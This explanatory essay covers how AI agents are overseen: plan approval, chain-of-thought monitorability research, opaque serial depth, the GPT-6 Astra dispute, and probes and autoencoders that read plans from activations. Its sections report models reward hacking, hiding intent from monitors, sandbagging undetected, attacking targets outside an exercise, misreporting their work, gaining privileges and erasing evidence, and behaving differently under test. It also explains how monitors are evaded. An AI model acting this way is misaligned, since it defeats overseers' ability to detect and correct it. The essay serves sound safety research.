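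An alarm for every departure from the plan would go off too often to be useful. It would go off in about three-quarters of Qwen3.6-35B's bug-fixing runs, and many of those departures would be harmless or helpful. Liu and colleagues suggest responding to harmful departures with a reminder or a revised plan, but software must then be able to detect which ones are harmful.

Felder and colleagues propose requiring new approval when the scope, assumptions or evidence behind a plan change. This lets the agent adapt while leaving the decision to the operator. But somebody has to notice the change, and an agent that forgets the plan or quietly does something else won't trigger a new request the way an open revision would.

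Permissions can fill that gap by requiring approval for departures from the plan that would otherwise go unreported. If the storage agent can't move the March backup and tries to delete it instead, the harness blocks the unplanned deletion and asks the engineer whether to allow it. The engineer may still make the wrong decision, but the backup won't be deleted before they decide.

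## Can an agent's intentions be read in its written reasoning?

An agent's written reasoning may include considerations that it leaves out of the plan it shows. The storage agent might write "remove redundant data" in its plan but note in its chain of thought, the text it writes for its own use as it works, that nobody has compared the old backups with the live database and that a comparison would take days. An engineer who read that note would have a reason to refuse the deletion. In the earlier calculation, reading the reasoning as well as the plan would raise *v*, the chance that a harm is visible before it happens.

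A chain of thought can show only what the agent considered. If the agent never wondered whether the backups held unique records, for example, its reasoning would not mention the possibility.

### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, neural networks built as a fixed stack of layers. To produce each token, which is a word or part of one, the model passes numbers up through the stack once. A result from layer 50 can feed into layer 51, but it can reach layer 10 only if the model turns it into a token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the stack allows therefore has to go through written text at some point.

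The number of successive steps matters more than the amount of work. A transformer can compare thousands of file names at once, because no comparison depends on another. But to work out whether the company may delete the March backup, the agent has to find out whose records the backup holds, then which contracts cover those customers, then how long each contract requires the company to keep the records.

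*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases the best-known case for monitoring on this limit. Its 41 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The paper distinguishes between needing to think out loud and having a propensity to do so. A model may write out its reasoning from habit even when it could finish the task without writing anything, and a monitor can learn a lot from that reasoning. Training or circumstances can change the habit, but a model cannot skip writing that it needs to complete the task.

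An agent probably needs written reasoning to plan a long act of sabotage while avoiding detection, but it can delete a backup without any. Korbak and colleagues say it is an open question whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work.

Also, even when a model needs to pass some information through its written reasoning, people may not be able to understand the text. Whether they can depends on how the model was trained. A model first learns to predict large amounts of human writing, so it tends to use words as people do. Developers then improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. If they reward only the final answer, training puts little pressure on the model to keep its reasoning presentable, and the reasoning can contain things that the model has learned to leave out of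 its answers. Monitors have found explicit statements such as "Let's hack" in models' reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile. Much more reinforcement learning might cause the text to drift away from readable English. Developers might also start grading the reasoning itself, for instance to make it shorter, or adopt designs that need less of it. The paper asked developers to measure how well monitoring works, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It did not ask them to preserve monitoring in every case, since grading the reasoning might make a model much safer while making monitoring only slightly less effective. It also made no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but companies would face pressure to make the reasoning look harmless.

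### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of what an agent does. The monitor is usually a second language model, and the property might be whether the agent will destroy data. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, an agent that reasons candidly in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that can't read French.

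This standard is less demanding than faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect the process that produced the answer. An agent's reasoning could leave out most of what happened inside the network and still make it obvious that the agent is about to delete something.

Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test:

- An intervention test changes something in the agent's input and checks whether its behaviour changes. The engineer might tell the storage agent that the company will replace it unless the bill falls. If the agent then deletes more, a monitor should be able to find the threat's influence in its reasoning.
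- A process test uses a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a particular theorem. If the agent gets the right answer, the monitor should find the theorem.
- An outcome-property test asks about something the researchers can establish independently. If an agent passes all the tests on an impossible programming task, it must have tampered with them, and the monitor should find signs of that.

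The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. The reviewing engineer in the earlier calculation, who caught 60% of harmful plans and rejected 5% of good ones, would score 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because, with one harmful plan in fifty, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

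Guan and colleagues found that monitors given only the reasoning did much better than monitors given only the actions and final answers. Monitors given everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not materially reduce monitorability. Replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons at greater length gave similar ability and higher monitorability, but used more computing power. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped. They concluded that most of the models they tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

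### Five conditions for monitoring

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions and proposes that developers report on each.

| Condition | One way it can fail | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its reasoning and needs to do so for complex work | It reasons in its activations instead | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the design |
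| People can read the text | The text drifts into compressed shorthand | A readability score from 0 to 4 |
| The text reflects the actual computation | The model justifies an answer it had already reached | Results from several faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or a rationalisation misleads it | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past it |
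| Reading the reasoning adds something | The actions alone are just as informative | Detection rates with and without the reasoning |

If an early condition fails, meeting the later ones is of little use. For example, a highly capable monitor can't do much if the agent writes down none of its reasoning. The last condition is about whether protecting written reasoning is worth the effort, which it is only while that reasoning improves detection.

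A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways, so researchers need several tests. They can add a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They can alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer may not have depended on the reasoning. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording may have carried information that an ordinary reader would miss.

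Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and found that none of the three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had reported all five indicators, although each indicator had been reported by at least one of them. Because the companies use different tests, an outsider can't yet say whose models are easier to monitor.

### When necessary reasoning leaves out a cause

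A model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer, yet that reasoning may omit something that influenced the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) showed this with four fairly small open models in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. In one task, the models diagnosed thyroid disease from a patient's details and laboratory results. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without it.

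To find out whether a detail such as the patient's sex mattered, they compared runs with and without it. Let *p*₁ be the share of correct diagnoses when the prompt includes the patient's sex, and *p*₀ the share when it does not. Then at least

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the correct diagnoses in the first group owe something to that detail. With invented figures of 50% and 40%, this is (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5, or one-fifth. A monitorable model should mention the influence of sex in at least a fifth of those answers. If it did so in only 2% of them, it would score 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1 out of 1.

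In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses that required written reasoning, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues explain how this can happen. The model may need to write to convert the laboratory results into familiar units, but the patient's sex can then affect the diagnosis in a single unwritten pass. The storage agent might likewise need two pages to add up its costs, while a preference for deleting over archiving affects its decision in one unwritten step. The writing therefore has to be necessary for whatever the monitor is looking for, not just for the task as a whole.

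They suggest, but have not yet shown, that monitoring will become reliable when the behavior to be detected takes many consecutive steps. If they are right, monitors should be better at finding long plans than at finding biases, such as a slight preference for the cheaper option. An example of a long plan is a scheme to copy backups, shorten the archive's retention period and then delete the originals, where the steps depend on one another.

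### What training does to the reasoning

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. But written reasoning can become less informative even when nobody grades it, as Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

Researchers trained three models with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the training rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, the model scored two responses that people had liked equally, and the training rewarded it for scoring the one from Google's Gemini above the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the training rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model with the correct reward.

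The wrongly rewarded models did what the reward favoured at least 93% of the time on the first two tasks and at least 59% on the third. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases on average. On the word-limit task, the models wrote answers up to three times too long while their reasoning was mostly about how to stay within the limit.

In the terms of the earlier safety analysis, the developers wanted X but trained the model for a slightly different X′. The model's written reasoning repeated X, because X was in the prompt, while its behaviour served X′. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to discover an agent's real objective by reading its reasoning.

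Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. A language model compared high-reward and low-reward samples from training and described what it guessed the reward favoured. When Yan and Hewitt put this description in the prompt during training, the models began to discuss it. One wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method did not require anyone to know beforehand what was wrong with the reward.

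In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried a more general method, which rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about the output that follows. They sampled several chains of thought and outputs for the same prompt, then compared how likely an output was after its own chain of thought with how likely it was, on average, after all the sampled chains.

Suppose the storage agent produces four chains of thought, and one ends in a deletion. The model gives that deletion a probability of 0.8 after the chain that led to it and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.35, and the reward is based on the logarithm of 0.8 / 0.35, which is about 0.83. If the reasoning were so generic that the deletion was equally likely after all four chains, the ratio would be 1 and the reward 0. The method also penalises the model for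 changing what it does after a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from developing a private code.

In one experiment, the team first trained a model to write less, which lowered its score for complete and readable reasoning from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. In another, they started with a model that had learned to conceal faulty programs from a monitor. With their method, a monitor still missed most of these programs, but the share it caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

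### Latent reasoning and opaque serial depth

All these methods depend on the reasoning appearing as text, but latent reasoning stays in the model's activations. Some experimental models feed their final activations back in as the next input, without producing a token in between. A looped (or recurrent-depth) transformer still writes tokens but runs some of its layers several times before each one.

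Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure of how much a model's design lets it do unseen. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out between one human-readable point and the next, where each operation depends on the one before it and has at most two inputs.

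Their small worked example is a network with one input number, two layers of four units each, and one output number:

| Part of the network | Operations that must happen in turn | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | multiply, then apply a simple function | 2 |
| Second layer | multiply, add four numbers, then apply the function | 4 |
| Output | multiply, then add four numbers | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

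Adding four numbers has a depth of two because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the totals. With eight units in a layer, the depth would be three. Widening a network therefore adds little depth, while adding layers increases it steadily.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits between 4,490 and 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's figure. They also cite a result from complexity theory that, under widely held assumptions, shallow computations cannot solve some problems of choosing actions with uncertain results, even with a great deal of parallel work. A model with limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

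The measure depends on which points count as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set a specific standard. Roughly, a point counts if the model produces ordinary tokens there and learned their meanings from human material. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research, the group behind this version, gives the approximate formula

layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17),

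where the width is the number of activations per token in each layer, and both logarithms are rounded up. Take an invented model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for 131,072 tokens. Its depth is 60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Changing how it runs gives very different results:

| How the model runs | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Writes a token after each pass | 5,160 |
| Runs all its layers twice before each token | 10,320 |
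| Feeds its activations back 1,000 times without writing | 5,160,000 |

Anyone who knows a model's design can calculate this depth before training, when the developer can still easily choose another design. But depth measures only how much reasoning the model could do without writing it down, so the figure would not change if training made the written text unreadable. It can also overstate that amount. Redwood attributes the high figure for one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to a flaw in how the measure is defined.

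Monitoring might still be possible without written reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared written and latent reasoning by testing whether monitors could tell that a model had relied on a hint. Success depended more on the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. This finding is of little help to the storage engineer, who can read English but has no access to the model's activations.

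### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim (2026) describes the reaction in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* ("neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was also alarmed.

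Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. If the figure is right, Astra is very different from the model in the last row of the table and must still write out long reasoning. But Redwood Research argues that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of growth in depth among ordinary models.

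Two days after the report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Astra tended to write shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes wrote almost none. When Astra wrote more, the difference in monitorability mostly disappeared, but not on every test. A monitor that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, while one that saw only the model's actions did better, though partly for reasons unrelated to greater openness.

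OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute also measured abilities that could make monitoring harder:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on mathematics problems without written reasoning (the institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeyed an instruction about the form or content of its reasoning (the institute) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

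The time horizon is the length of problem that the model solves half the time. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the first result. The other two rows measure controllability, a model's ability to shape its own reasoning on request. Before Astra, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had described the lack of this ability as reassuring.

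OpenAI also told the models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the reasoning had caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, but it caught fewer than 11% of Astra's. Astra was much worse at hiding reasoning that it needed to write. When OpenAI asked it to solve hard mathematical problems in secret while doing other work, a monitor that saw everything caught it every time. These results support the argument from necessity, but they also show how much monitoring now depends on the model needing to write its reasoning down.

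The cause of the decline is still unclear. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in the architecture are not specifically responsible for Astra's greater controllability. That doesn't explain why Astra can do so much more without written reasoning, an increase that OpenAI found was correlated with the greater controllability. Redwood thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. OpenAI's reply to its critics seems sound on whether Astra reasons mainly in neuralese, but its own measurements support the critics' view that monitoring has become harder.

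OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. That makes misbehaviour less likely but also means people have to rely more on the model's good conduct, which monitoring is supposed to check. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring deteriorate beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it did not put a number on that limit.

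The decline extends beyond OpenAI. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier ones, though still legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to publish the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes. An outside evaluator would verify the figures, and could do so without seeing the designs by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Companies would also share their evidence on monitorability and publish a policy on how they trade off monitorability against performance.

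This would have been useful in the Astra dispute, where the public had only an anonymous report and one sentence from OpenAI. Disclosure has limited power, though. OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability and drew a good deal of criticism, but it still released the model. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, goes a little further in one respect. It recommends that companies make monitorability a key measure in decisions about development and deployment.

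### The limits of judging text

A more general objection applies to every safeguard that judges a model's language, even if the model is candid. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that no program can perfectly enforce a ban on outputs with a certain meaning or effect just by inspecting the outputs. Better engineering would not remove this limit, which also applies to guards that are themselves language models.

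"Never delete a customer's only record" is a rule about an effect, so whether a command breaks it depends on what the live database contains at the time. Software can exactly enforce a rule about form, such as "Never run the delete command", but that rule also blocks useful deletions.

Supporters of monitoring can accept all this. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* notes that the result sets no minimum average error, so a guard may be accurate enough for ordinary use. Korbak and colleagues say from the start that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, as every other known method does, and recommend it as an additional layer. They add that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the agent can easily try again. The objection does mean that the absence of an alarm cannot be treated as proof of safety. When a loss would be irreversible, it is also a reason to back up the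 monitor with a firm restriction, such as storage that keeps deleted files for thirty days.

### How laboratories use monitors now

OpenAI's monitors read Astra's reasoning, actions and outputs together. Since the breach of Hugging Face, the company has extended its internal monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, including during training and tests, and it launched the model with a similar system for customer use. The internal system ranks the problems it finds by urgency and pages the security team about the most urgent ones. The team can then stop the work.

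In OpenAI's simulated sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that saw everything caught Astra almost every time. The production system was less reliable because Astra sometimes kept its sabotage from being ranked most urgent. An alert can therefore be raised but not read in time. Davies and Bearman also note that outside testers have found some activity that such systems don't cover.

Reasoning comes before the action it leads to, so a monitor could in principle hold the action until it has checked the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues mention blocking a flagged response, replacing it with a safer one, or reviewing it. OpenAI's public statements don't make clear whether its monitoring works before or after the agent acts. Before the launch, OpenAI described "monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity", which could mean a check before each action or an interruption afterwards.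 Gizmodo quotes another OpenAI statement, that monitoring will "rapidly detect and contain potentially misaligned actions", which sounds more like a response to actions already under way. Paging a person is certainly a response of that kind, and it could end an intrusion that takes days but would be too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

An agent's written reasoning often contains some sign of its intentions before it acts. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises, and it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. In the runs the institute examined for this, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the task allowed, and often went beyond those limits anyway. A monitor that held back risky actions could have used those passages. Astra also sometimes wrote that it thought its surroundings were simulated, so the institute doesn't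 know how far the behaviour would carry over to real systems.

Operators outside the laboratories who use a commercial model typically receive a summary of its reasoning instead of the raw text. In the institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long hacking exercises. If the storage agent ran on such a model, the developer's monitor might receive the note about the unchecked backups without the context that showed why it mattered to this company. The engineer could find out why, but might never see the note.

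## Can a plan be read from a model's internal activations?

An agent can leave a deletion out of both its written plan and its chain of thought, but the network still has to compute the decision to delete. Whoever runs the model can record the numbers this computation produces, called activations. If people could read a plan from the activations, they would not have to rely on what the agent writes. They would need evidence that the activations contain information about the agent's future actions and that the agent uses that information when it acts.

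### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from another model's activations. Suppose a developer has records of 3,000 runs of the storage agent. For each run, the developer saves the activations from just before the agent's first action and notes whether the agent later deleted a backup. The developer then trains a probe to predict the deletions from the activations. If the probe also does well on new runs, the activations contain information about the deletion before it happens.

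That doesn't mean the agent has planned anything. The activations may only record that the backups are old, and old backups are often deleted. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, but producing them takes no planning.

A powerful probe can also mislead researchers by computing the plan itself. If the activations contain a map of a maze, the probe could compute a route through it even if the agent never plans beyond its next step. The probe might also memorise its training examples. Researchers therefore often use linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, or check whether accuracy keeps rising with probe size.

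To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change the activations and check whether the model's behavior changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. The developer might copy activations from a run in which the agent archives a backup into a run in which it would have deleted the backup. If the agent now archives the backup, the copied activations affected its choice. Steering works similarly but adds a fixed pattern to the activations, such as the average difference between activations in runs that end in archiving and runs that end in deletion.

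Interventions also provide limited evidence, because a successful patch may show only that inserted information can influence a model, not that the model uses that information in normal operation (Ma and Rui, 2026, *Where's the Plan?*).

### Look-ahead in game-playing networks

Some of the clearest evidence of planning inside a neural network comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and picks a move in a single pass. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

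In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether those for h4 affected the decision to move the knight, and they found that they did. Across all the puzzles, replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the chance of the right first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Apart from two squares of obvious importance, no other square had even a third of that effect. A simple probe also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

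In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies greatly between positions. In 2025, Thomas Bush and others reported planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. That planning, too, affected what the networks did.

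But a network may find a plan and not act on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have played after each of its layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer produced the winning move but the final output was a different move. In these positions, the look-ahead worked normally and the winning line was still readable in the activations, but the last layers overrode it, usually replacing a forcing move such as a sacrifice with a quieter one. When the researchers steered the network away from its bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

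Anyone who read the plan from a middle layer would have predicted a move that the network didn't play. In the storage case, an inspector might be reassured to find "archive the backups" halfway through the network, even though later layers replaced it with a plan to delete them. Chess is also unusually easy to inspect, because the rules are fixed, researchers know which activations belong to which square, and each puzzle has a known best answer.

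### Rhymes planned in advance

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a simple kind of planning in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which the model had to add a rhyming line to "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". By the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next one, its activations represented "rabbit". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

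The change affected the middle of the line as well as the last word. Researchers call it forward planning when a model chooses a later word, and backward planning when it shapes the words that lead up to that word. Backward planning is the stronger sign of a plan, since a model could otherwise write the line without a rhyme in mind and choose one only at the end.

The Anthropic study relied on a few examples from a private model, so Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it at a single token. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as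 often as they normally produced the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and present from one billion parameters upwards, though weaker in small models.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of their tests asked models to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a model must already represent "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an", and the smallest ones always chose "a". When a model failed, strengthening its representation of the planned noun made "an" much more likely, so the model was using that representation to choose the article.

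The larger models that Hanna and Ameisen tested also chose rhymes in advance, and altering the rhyme representation produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the altered lines did not prepare for the new rhyme. A model steered towards it reached it equally often whether it continued the altered line or the original. They conclude that planning increases with model size, but even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

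Both teams tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of model does not fully explain the disagreement. Maar and colleagues asked whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen asked whether an altered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does. The second test is harder, so a model with a weak tendency to build towards a rhyme could pass only the first. Hanna and Ameisen also altered only some of the rhyme features, because their search rules did not find them all.

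Ma and Rui looked at where the rhyme information sits. Their probes could find the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then copied activations from a line with a different rhyme, across all layers at once, and counted how often the second line switched to that rhyme:

| Model | Activations replaced at the last word of the first line | Activations replaced at the line break |
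|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. The other two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, which may only mean that they retrieved the word they had to rhyme with. This also weakens the claim that planning is universal, because that last word was the only position where steering worked in every model Maar and colleagues tested. Still, the changes they found in the middle of the new lines are hard to explain without some planning.

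The result for Llama-3.1-70B shows how a probe could mislead someone inspecting an agent. A probe at the line break would have indicated a plan, but changing the activations there had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

### An agent's moves through a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to decode a whole series of actions. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, many with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and moved one square at a time.

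The researchers recorded the model's activations just before and just after it reasoned about its first move, then trained probes on 3,000 runs to predict its next ten moves. Each probe had to predict all ten at once, so it could not base one prediction on another. Two-layer probes generally did best. A four-layer probe did no better overall, which suggests that the probes were not simply solving the mazes themselves.

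| First moves predicted, all correct | Random guessing | Two-layer probe, before reasoning | Two-layer probe, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 41.5% | 66.49% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 7.3% | lower |
| 6 | 0.02% | 5.0% | lower |
| 7 | 0.006% | 3.8% | lower |

Activations taken after the agent reasoned gave better predictions for up to four moves, but activations taken before it reasoned gave better predictions for five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the activations represent more about the next action and less about the wider layout. Another of their probes, which reconstructed the agent's map of the grid, got about 75% of squares right before reasoning and 60% afterwards.

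Random guessing is easy to beat here because an agent crossing open ground often moves several squares in the same direction. A probe that detected only the goal's rough location would sometimes predict five moves correctly, so the 7.3% is weak evidence that the model had planned those moves.

Predicting the next action correctly two-thirds of the time would be of little use to an operator, because an approval step already shows that action with certainty. The operator needs to know the later steps, but the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly only about once in 14 attempts. There were also only four possible moves at each step, whereas a storage agent can write any command.

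The study also did not show that the model used the information the probes read. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the tokens where the probes had read them, did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer, either at the tokens that described the grid or immediately before the answer.

The agent's beliefs may be more useful to an overseer than its moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map decoded from the agent's activations. In those cases the agent seems to have been pursuing its goal with a faulty map, although the probe may have introduced some of the errors. A similar readout from the storage agent might reveal its mistaken belief that the live database is complete, even if the agent never listed that assumption in its plan.

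### Decoding the next paragraph

Work on ordinary prose has predicted text further ahead, but less precisely. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took activations from Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to recover the paragraph the model was about to write. In one method, they placed the activations in a copy of the model that had no other text and let it write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, which a separate program turned back into text.

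The linear map produced a paragraph on a related subject or closer 76% of the time, compared with 4% for a model given no information about the paragraph. It matched the real paragraph's details moderately well only 3% of the time. The copied model produced a paragraph on a related subject or closer less often (43%), but matched the details moderately well more often (15%). When the original model wrote the paragraph again with all the earlier text available, it matched the details that well 79% of the time. Overall, the activations helped about as much as seeing the first five tokens of the paragraph.

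The engineer might learn from a readout of this quality that the next part of the storage agent's work concerns old backups, but not whether the agent will copy or delete them. The engineer would also get little advance notice. In a similar test on Gemma 2 9B, the next paragraph's topic became clearly visible only at the paragraph break. Recovering an outline of a whole document from the activations at its start worked even less well.

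Pochinkov and colleagues count any information that can be decoded beforehand as planning. Under Hanna and Ameisen's stricter standard, these results show only that the model holds some information about what comes next.

### Activations in plain language

A probe answers only the question it was trained on, so somebody has to suspect a particular behaviour first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method at Anthropic that avoids this. It uses two language models. One turns the activations at a single token into a short description in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which encourages the descriptions to capture what the activations contain. The score is

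1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the originals from their mean).

Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. Anthropic's versions reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic has used these descriptions to examine models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

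A case from Claude Mythos Preview is closer to what an operator would want to know. The model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and added a line saying it had not. The descriptions described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, though the model had written nothing about a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that an early version of the same model also found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

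The method also picks up signs that a model suspects it is being tested. On ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model's written output never mentioned it. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use, so this matters for any inspection before release.

### Can the descriptions be trusted?

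The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for general themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. Details are the least reliable part of the descriptions, but an operator who has to decide about 1,400 named backups needs them to be right.

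Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims in descriptions of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by briefly rewarding true statements and penalising false ones. When they did this for longer, the descriptions became vague and hedged. They could check only claims about the text the model was reading, and nobody can check claims about what the model intends as directly.

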